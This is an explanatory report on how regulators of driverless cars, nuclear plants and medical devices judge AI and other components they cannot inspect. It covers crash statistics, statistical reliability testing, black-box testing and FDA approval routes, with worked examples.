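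NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the requirement for three years in a streamlined form. Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage.

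Deciding which incidents should be reported is also hard. The UN rules count some crashes partly by whether a vehicle was towed, and the Alliance warns that a robotaxi may need towing after trivial damage to a sensor. American data support this warning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often collect a car simply because it can't resume driving by itself.

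Type approval lets an assessor stop a dangerous vehicle before it reaches the road, but only if the evidence reveals the danger. Recalls deal with dangers that appear later, after the public has been exposed to them. Learned components make these later dangers more likely, so in-service reporting is probably the most useful thing the UN rules add to type approval.

### What the industry standards add

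Car makers base much of their safety case on industry standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error, so it offers little help when a detector has no fault but still misses a person.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for weaknesses in the design, which the standard calls functional insufficiencies, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. They classify each scenario as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. If they find in testing that low sun blinds the detector, that scenario becomes known, and they can add a radar or restrict when the car may drive itself.

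Undiscovered hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because engineers can't list them, but engineers can estimate how often they occur. If 6,000 representative encounters with pedestrians reveal no new hazard, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that all undiscovered hazards together affect fewer than 1 encounter in 2,000.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, analyse the component's errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process resembles learning assurance, and the data checks are just as difficult when a supplier keeps the training data secret.

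UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It lists topics the safety case has to address and common mistakes, and it calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a failure rate or a number of test miles. Its most useful idea for an opaque model is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, a maker that claims its detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 2,000 can count how often a laser scanner finds a person the detector missed. More misses than the claim allows would undermine the safety case before anyone is hurt.

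### Buying a closed perception model

When a car maker applies for approval of a vehicle containing a supplier's encrypted detector, it has to justify the safety of a component it can't inspect. ISO 26262 provides two established ways to divide the work. A development interface agreement sets out which company does each safety task and what evidence they exchange. The supplier can also develop the detector as a "safety element out of context", designing it for assumed conditions before knowing which vehicle will use it. The car maker then has to check that those assumptions hold for its vehicle.

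Suppose the supplier reports no misses in 6,000 encounters filmed with a camera 1.4 metres above the road, and the car maker wants to use the detector in a van with its camera at 2.2 metres (invented figures). The supplier's result does not apply directly, because people look different from a higher camera. The car maker could stage 600 encounters with its own van. If the detector misses nobody, that shows only that it misses fewer than 1 person in 200, ten times the limit of 1 in 2,000. The 600 encounters could reveal a serious problem with the new camera position, but to show that the detector meets the limit, the car maker must still argue that the supplier's 6,000 encounters are relevant to the van.

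The car maker should therefore ask for each of the supplier's test results and the conditions of each test, even if the weights stay secret. It should also ask for a description of the training data, a list of known weaknesses and a promise to pass on misses that other customers discover. A supplier unwilling to give these to a customer could show them directly to the assessor, as Daedalean did with aviation regulators. If the supplier refuses that too, the car maker can't justify strong claims about the detector and would have to rely on other sensors or limit the vehicle to speeds at which a simple laser scanner can detect obstacles in time for it to stop.

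### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence from public roads concerns Waymo, because it publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in a 2025 peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, and Human Progress reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

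Waymo has since extended the comparison with human drivers to 271.3 million miles. It bases the human crash rate on police-reported crashes in the same cities, leaves out motorways, and adjusts the rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of 50 million miles and is independent of Waymo. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years.

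Di Lillo and colleagues instead used insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results, including a comparison with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance systems.

| Comparison | Million miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
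| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 | Injury claims | 92%; 90% against recent cars |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Crashes reportable to police | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 | Injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated from its crash counts, with the human crash rate taken as exact, so they exclude any error in that rate. The correction for unreported crashes could be one source of error, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

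Critics object to the average human driver as a benchmark, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a system "safe". In their study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for speed limits. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

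Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there are fewer people to hurt. In Jang's data, which cover several companies and only fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless rate rises to 44% for cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the two overall injury rates.

This doesn't account for Waymo's lower rate of crashes of all kinds. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. The evidence is weaker for some other crashes. In the same study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record is more encouraging, with 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with the 65 expected at the human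 rate.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than human drivers do on similar city streets. They provide no evidence about another company's ADS, even one with the same sensors.

### Is there enough evidence about deaths?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate for the same urban areas, the expected number of Waymo cars in fatal crashes would have been about 1.1. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a 1 in 3 chance of no fatal crashes.

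The longer record, 271.3 million miles, comes closer to showing whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the same human rate, about six cars would have been in fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, and its figures imply about three crashes with either. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of doing at least this well if all three were fatal, and less than a 2% chance if only one was.

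Even that result would depend on the choice of benchmark. The prediction of six deaths is based on roads that are generally faster than Waymo's. The national death rate that RAND used predicts only about three, and at that rate a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 20% chance of one death or none. Waymo also sets a crash aside as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so its count could rise. Its cars may well kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the published data aren't yet enough to establish that.

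### Stopped school buses

In 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. American drivers must stop for these lights because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after media reports of the incident. In its notice, the agency wrote that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there had probably been other cases.

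Texas officials then reported at least 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars driving past a stopped school bus illegally. The company put this down partly to a software issue, which led cars to slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, although it had already updated all of them by 17 November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time.

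The update may not have stopped the violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded another on 1 December, two weeks after the last car was updated. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request to suspend service in Texas school districts.

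Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash rate, so cars could keep doing it while their safety statistics stayed excellent. An assessor could easily stage the situation on a test track. But the cars often slowed down or stopped before passing the bus, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

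## How do nuclear regulators treat components they cannot open?

Nuclear plants already use many devices whose makers keep the source code secret. Relays, sensors and valve controllers that used to be purely electrical or mechanical now often contain a microprocessor, and the industry calls those that do smart devices. Each does a narrow job, and the plant can adjust a few settings but can't change the program. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both have procedures for accepting such devices in safety roles. These procedures are the closest precedent in nuclear regulation for a machine-learning model whose weights cannot be inspected.

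### Britain's two-part test

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, asks the plant's operator for two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the maker developed the device to suitable standards and tested every function. Most makers design for general industry, so British assessors usually compare their work with IEC 61508 instead of a nuclear standard. "Independent confidence building" means that people independent of the maker examine the finished product, preferably using different methods. They might analyse the source code, study service records or run statistical tests.

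If the maker's development process has gaps, the operator has to compensate with further work, and can't count that work again as an independent check.

The evidence ONR expects depends on the device's safety class, and Class 1 is the most demanding. The test counts below come from the zero-failure bound at 99% confidence. ONR doesn't require statistical testing in every case.

| Safety class | Strongest claim normally allowed | Failure-free tests to support it | If the maker withholds the source code |
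|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 failure in 100 demands | about 460 | Other checks, such as extra testing, may be enough |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 | Statistical testing may be appropriate after all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | ONR expects rigorous analysis of the code |

Without a robust justification, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally won't accept a claim that a computer-based system fails less often than 3 times in 10 demands. It also expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code, whatever the system's safety class.

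Makers often show safety assessors evidence about a device that most buyers can't see. Parkes (2022) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* that ONR expects the operator's assessors to have access to the maker's confidential evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement.

### What black-box tests have found

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, tests components it cannot open. In one project, engineers tested relays that protect gas circulator motors and showed with high confidence that the relays fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. The tests cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took two years, partly because of the pandemic. Writing the test specification took three to six months, and running the tests and analysing the results took about six more.

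Another project tested a detector that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. Engineers ran more than 3,000 simulated changes, each lasting about a minute, and the detector missed some that were just beyond the limit. It rounded its time setting down to the nearest multiple of 5 seconds, which its documentation didn't mention. If it was checking for a change of 60 units in 5 seconds, it would have missed a steady change of 10 units per second, which takes 6 seconds to reach 60 units. The engineers changed the settings, and the detector passed every test in a new set.

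EDF tested a new controller for a steam pressure relief valve without full information about its control algorithm. The engineers connected it to a simulated plant and compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and the obsolete controller it was replacing. The comparison showed that they had configured the new controller incorrectly.

These results are encouraging for black-box testing because the tests found real problems that the documentation had left out. But the tests depended on engineers knowing exactly what each device should do.

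Some of EDF's black-box tests do not support a failure rate. For some motor speed drives, engineers tried many kinds of starts and restarts but did not claim that these matched the mix in real operation. Kuball treats such tests as a source of qualitative confidence that is useful for examining a particular concern.

### Commercial-grade dedication in the United States

American nuclear plants normally buy safety components from suppliers with a nuclear quality-assurance programme. They can instead buy an ordinary commercial product and show that it is good enough for the safety role. The NRC calls this procedure commercial-grade dedication and sets it out in 10 CFR Part 21.

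The buyer, or a company acting for it, first lists the item's critical characteristics, which are the properties it must have to do its safety job. For a relay, these might include its response time and its ability to withstand an earthquake. Engineers then verify each characteristic by inspection, test or analysis. They may also survey the supplier's quality controls, watch the item being made or study its performance record.

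A digital device also has to be dependable, which partly means that its maker designed the software well. Buyers can't measure design quality on the finished device, so they usually need the maker's records. In 2022 the NRC endorsed industry guidance that lets buyers rely partly on an accredited certifier's assessment against IEC 61508.

Dedication would be harder for a learned component. Engineers could easily check how quickly a neural network responds, but to check that it recognises any developing pump fault, they would first have to define such a fault, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian".

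### Five thousand simulated emergencies

The best-known nuclear example of statistical testing is the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that engineers tested the final version of the system on 5,000 simulated demands. The tests supported a claim, at 99% confidence, that the system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. Supporting that claim takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, slightly fewer than the engineers ran.

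To build representative tests for a reactor's shutdown system, engineers work out which events could require a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and how often each occurs. They also model how temperature, pressure, coolant flow and the number of neutrons change during each event. The system resets after every shutdown, so each test can start from the same state.

The results are relatively easy to judge because every simulated event should make the system shut down the reactor. If the system ever fails to do so, engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero.

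A system that triggered a shutdown regardless of its inputs would pass all 5,000 tests, so engineers need separate evidence about false alarms, which ONR treats as possible starting points for accidents.

It is less clear how much the licence depended on such tests. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a reactor protection system with the same reliability target. The system's licensing was based on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered the statistical demonstration. ONR's guide still puts software design and analysis first, although it highly recommends statistical testing for demonstrating numerical reliability.

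Sizewell B's primary system and its hard-wired secondary system were allowed to fail together on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, a figure that meant multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000. ONR regards it as an open question whether such multiplication is valid for two complex computer systems, so it normally expects one of the two to be simple hardware.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that testing two systems supports a much weaker reliability claim if their failures may be linked. Suppose engineers run 5,000 failure-free tests on each of two different computer systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. At 99% confidence, each system fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,100 demands. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two limits gives about 1 in 1.2 million for both systems failing on the same demand. In the worst case, however, both systems contain the same fault. Every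 test of either system is then a test for that fault, and the 10,000 tests together support a limit of only about 1 in 2,200.

### What carries over to a neural network

Suppose a plant used a neural network to order shutdowns based on temperature, pressure and coolant flow. If the weights were fixed and the system was reset between tests, 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the same claim as at Sizewell B, and nobody would need to read the weights.

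A network that detects fires from camera images is a harder case, for the same reasons as a pedestrian detector. A fire detector trained in one building may also work less well in another.

Evidence about development carries over less well to a learned component, which has no detailed requirements to check its code and weights against. The British procedure treats source code as the most valuable thing to get from a smart device's maker. For a learned component, the training data and test records would probably be more useful.

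Repairs are also different. Once EDF's engineers knew about the strain detector's rounding, they could fix it by changing a setting. ONR tells inspectors that if independent checks find many faults, the operator must re-examine the production process for similar errors. When a network misses an event, there may be no identifiable error to look for elsewhere.

ONR also limits statistical testing to systems that act on demand, so the Sizewell B method wouldn't suit a network that continuously adjusted a reactor's controls.

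### The three regulators' paper

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US NRC published a set of principles for AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains neither requirements nor guidance, so an operator can't obtain approval simply by following it. Its main tool is a grid that sorts uses of AI by how much the system does without people and how serious a failure would be.

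| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: developers may have more flexibility | Region 2: people have less time to correct errors, and the model needs careful upkeep |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: people can check the output, but an unnoticed error could be serious. Example: a tool that helps design safety systems | Region 4: people may be unable to check the output in time. Example: AI-optimised control or protection |

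The regulators don't use the grid to calculate risk, and it can be hard to place a system on it correctly. They give the example of an AI tool that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which force the reactor to shut down too. To use invented figures, suppose these events rise from one a year to two, and the protection system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The expected time between failures to shut down the reactor falls from 1,000 years to 500, even though the AI has no connection to the protection system.

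For region 4, the regulators want either an AI system that works properly or more robust equipment that limits the harm if the AI fails. They accept that AI may sometimes be worth its risks. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box might damage the box, but it also spares workers a dose of radiation.

### Does no method exist?

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the zero-failure bound applies to a fixed neural network as well as to a relay. ONR itself recommends statistical testing for ordinary software.

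The statement is defensible if it means that no generally accepted method gives a failure probability that holds wherever the component is used. A test result applies only to the version and operational profile tested, and a system that keeps learning in service soon differs from the tested version.

The NRC has written that, even for conventional digital systems, there is no universally agreed method of quantifying reliability well enough to support its risk-based decisions. Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a statistical testing method for the agency to help address this. AI therefore makes an existing problem worse, and the regulators overstate the contrast with ordinary software in their statement.

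The regulators also argue that testing alone can't give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because the number of internal states multiplies as systems become more complex. But the number of statistical tests needed depends on the reliability target, not on the number of internal states. A relay and a network with a million weights both need about 4,600 tests to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure.

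Complexity makes it harder to know which inputs could cause a failure, and so whether the tests represent them. It also leaves the assessor with less evidence other than tests. Testing could give significant assurance that a shutdown network with a few physical inputs meets a modest target, but the regulators' pessimism is reasonable for a language model that advises control-room staff on any question they type.

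Nuclear regulators recommend getting the required reliability from the system's architecture. They suggest using conventional equipment to limit the AI's outputs, and keeping independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single part. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI. Dividing a large AI system into modules can help because engineers can then trace a fault to one module and contain it.

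Nuclear regulators are cautious about relying on human supervisors. Reactor operators can memorise an ordinary logic circuit and see when it malfunctions, but they can't do that with an opaque model. They may distrust the model and second-guess good advice, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it.

### Where things stood in 2026

Regulators have mostly been adapting existing rules. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need clarification. An applicant can therefore use the existing framework, but the framework doesn't provide the technical evidence for a particular network.

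The NRC held its latest public workshop on 15 September 2026, covering its own uses of AI and progress on technical and regulatory questions. NRC's *Super Intelligence* says a presidential order later that month led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The new term covers the same technologies, so an "SI" tool in an NRC document may be a simple classifier.

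ONR applies the same regulatory principles to AI as to any other technology, and plans to publish a revised edition of them by the end of 2026. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" to make clear that programmable chips are included. The draft edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), also covers AI that helps write a safety case. Under the draft, the case's owner should check what the AI produced and tell readers if the AI substantially influenced the case.

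The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together regulators, plant operators and technology specialists for two workshops to work through a mock safety case for a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the participants thought such a system could detect problems earlier, improve safety margins and cut costs. They wanted independent checks of its data, and tight limits to stop it being used in conditions outside its training.

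The participants also considered using the system's results to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would make an error much more serious, even if the AI only displayed information. For such uses they wanted several different safeguards, such as a physics model or fixed rules to confirm the AI's output. They concluded that being able to explain the output would not be enough for uses with higher safety consequences, and that such systems remained difficult to justify technically.

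The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also surveyed the opportunities and difficulties, and the NRC takes part in its technical exchanges on AI.

Most of the AI that nuclear companies use or are developing helps people with paperwork, inspection and planning. In November 2024, for example, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced a generative AI tool for searching plant documents. The 2025 agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* included talks on classifying incident reports, inspecting components visually, choosing how to arrange fuel in a reactor and, as a research topic, operating advanced reactors autonomously.

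No regulator has announced accepting a learned component for a safety function in an operating power reactor. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned from the safety consultancy, divides the work into three overlapping phases. Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase, which identifies gaps in knowledge. It placed the first acceptance of AI for functions with low reliability targets in the second phase, which lasts one to five years, and critical uses in the third, which lasts three to ten.

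Adelard suggests starting with systems that can't interfere with safety functions, then moving to ones that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits. One example is a network that can shut down equipment, with a conventional system as backup. Adelard grades risk partly by whether a monitor or a person would notice a failure. It leaves out how often failures occur because that may be hard to determine.

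AI may also enter nuclear plants through the smart devices they already buy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. A relay with such code would still run an ordinary program, which an assessor could analyse if the maker agreed to share the code.

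## How do medical-device regulators judge a model by its outputs?

Doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Regulators approve a drug mainly because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who didn't. They accept a blood test because its results agree with a more reliable way of diagnosing the disease. An opaque model that reads scans fits this tradition far better than aviation's, which relies on tracing requirements to code.

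The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but the accuracy of a model that reads scans can change with the scanner. Drug trials also often measure whether patients live longer or feel better, while studies of these models mostly measure agreement with experts, which is only indirect evidence that patients benefit.

### What 200 patients can show

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Assessors need both, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

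Suppose a model flags 180 of 200 patients who have a tumour, a sensitivity of 90%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

Wilson's method, which is more accurate for proportions near 100%, gives an interval of about 85% to 93%. If 5% of the people tested have a tumour, the maker must test about 4,000 people to find those 200 patients. Halving the margin of error requires testing four times as many people, or about 16,000.

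Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 4,000 people, 200 of whom have a tumour. It correctly flags 180 of those 200 but wrongly flags 380 of the 3,800 healthy people, so only 32% of the people it flags have a tumour. Makers can save time by testing the model on 200 scans with tumours and 200 without, all taken from an archive. In that test, the model would flag 200 scans, and 180 of them, or 90%, would show a tumour. That figure is a poor guide to how often a flag will be right in the clinic. The test can also overstate sensitivity if most of the archived tumours are large and obvious.

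These numbers are very coarse by aviation's standards. The interval means the model could miss anywhere from 7% to 15% of tumours. To show that it misses fewer than one in a billion, the maker would need to test it on about 3 billion patients with tumours. At 5% prevalence, that means testing 60 billion people, roughly seven times the world's population. Medical regulators can accept the coarser figure because radiologists also miss tumours, and the useful comparison is with the care a patient would otherwise get.

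### Three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in Class II. Makers use one of three main routes:

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
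|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II, with a comparable device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device in intended use, technology and performance |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no comparable device | Enough evidence of safety and effectiveness to justify a new category |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Clinical evidence that this device is safe and effective |

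Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The older device doesn't have to contain AI. A neural network that marks suspicious spots on scans could count as equivalent to a program with hand-written rules if it has the same intended use and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Equivalence is hard to establish with small samples. Suppose the older device has a sensitivity of 90% and the new one 88%. A maker who tests the devices on separate groups needs about 3,800 ill patients for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study of 200 would usually find no clear difference. If five successive devices each lost two points, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80% without any single comparison showing a clear drop.

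### What the FDA wants to see

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the agency's fullest account of the evidence it wants for a learned component. The agency issued it as draft guidance on 7 January 2025, and it will not bind manufacturers even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from the second-tier list the year before. It was still a draft in October 2026.

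Much of the draft deals with the assumptions behind the statistics. Test data should generally come from sites that didn't supply training data, because a model can learn the quirks of one hospital. The FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse American sites. Developers should have no access to the test data, and the people who establish the correct diagnosis shouldn't see the model's answer. The maker should set the criteria for success in advance and justify the sample size.

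The draft also calls for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, since a good average can hide poor performance in one group. Results for small groups are imprecise. If 20 of the 200 patients with tumours belong to one ethnic group and the model finds 18 of their tumours, the confidence interval for that group runs from 70% to 97%. The FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a firm conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

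When a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA wants to know how well the doctor and the device perform together. Makers of image-reading aids usually run a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the device. The model's sensitivity alone isn't enough to predict how the pair will perform. If doctors alone find 85% of tumours and the model finds 90% (invented figures), the pair might find 94% because they notice different tumours, or 86% because the doctors keep overruling correct flags.

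Besides examining outputs, the agency asks for a description of the model and its training that would let a competent AI practitioner build an equivalent one. If the maker started from a pre-trained model, it should say where it got the model and which dataset it was trained on. A company that had bought an encrypted scan reader couldn't provide these details without the supplier's help, even if the reader's clinical results were excellent.

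### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA does not review it. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information such as diagnoses and individual test results. It must support a health professional's judgement, not replace it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

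A program that suggests antibiotics and shows the test results and guideline behind each suggestion might qualify. A neural network that reports an 87% risk of sepsis without showing the basis for that figure probably would not. A program that reads images fails the first condition no matter how well its output is explained. The rule sends opaque models to device review, where the maker has to supply evidence of performance, rather than banning them.

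The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the software now needs only to summarize its general approach, as long as its intended professional user can understand the basis of the recommendation. The agency still sees more risk in urgent decisions, because a hurried doctor has less time to consider anything besides the software's answer.

Under this exemption, a program with a readable rationale can reach patients without any FDA review of its accuracy, while an opaque program that makes fewer mistakes has to go through review. A summary of how the software works in general may not show why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. The exemption makes most sense for software whose reasoning a doctor can check in the time available, such as a program that calculates a dose from weight and kidney function.

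### Software of unknown provenance

Medical-device makers have long used other people's software in their products. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, calls some of it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. A pre-trained network downloaded from the internet and a general-purpose language model both fit the definition.

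The standard doesn't require the maker to obtain the supplier's source code. The maker identifies the exact version of the software and, for riskier software, also specifies what it must do and what hardware and other software it needs. The maker then checks the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could create a hazard. To assign a safety class, the maker assumes the software will fail and judges how badly that failure could hurt someone, given the safeguards outside the software.

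This works well for a component that unpacks image files. It is harder to apply to a learned component, because its errors don't appear as numbered faults on a supplier's list, and "detect tumours" is no more precise a specification than "detect pedestrians". The assumption of failure is much easier to apply, because a maker can ask what happens to the patient when the model misses a tumour, and whether a doctor will also look at the scan, without knowing anything about the weights.

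Foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, widen the gap in the records. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the paper's proposal to evaluate the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the foundation model alone. This is sensible because the device maker's instructions, filters and screen design can all change what the user sees.

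The FDA also suggests a way to get information that model developers keep as trade secrets. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes voluntary "master files", in which a foundation-model developer would give information directly to the FDA. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The law firm WSGR notes that device makers would then not have to reproduce information they may not have. But a developer that earns little from medicine has little reason to take part.

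The evaluation would resemble a doctor's training. The maker would first run standard tests of the device's safety, clinical skill and ability to handle varied conditions, then confirm its performance on real or realistic cases, for example by running it silently alongside normal care. The FDA says that testing a representative sample of inputs may be impractical when users can type anything. Makers would still have to choose questions that resemble what patients will ask, and decide whether each free-text answer is wrong.

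*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper leaves sample sizes unresolved and doesn't explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria for such variable outputs. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. By June 2026 the FDA appeared not to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

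### A successful trial and a failed transfer

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many patients never see an eye specialist. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses this damage from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, where staff without experience in eye photography took the pictures. Specialists at a separate reading centre established the correct diagnosis from more detailed images.

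Among the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a goal of 85% set in advance. Specificity was 90.7% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%), against a goal of 82.5%, also set in advance. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity of, say, 83%. The FDA authorised the system through the De Novo route in April 2018.

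The trial is persuasive evidence because it tested the system in the clinics where it would work, with the kind of staff who would use it. Nobody needed to read the weights to interpret the trial's findings. However, the system couldn't produce a result for about 4% of participants, and a clinic has to send those people to a specialist or it will miss disease among them.

A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in an outside test than in its developer's own. Epic, the developer, which makes hospital record software, had reported an "area under the curve" between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so guessing gets 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues,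 2021) reports only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The study of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one case. Sensitivity also depends on who decides which patients have sepsis, so differing definitions may explain some of the gap between these results and Epic's.

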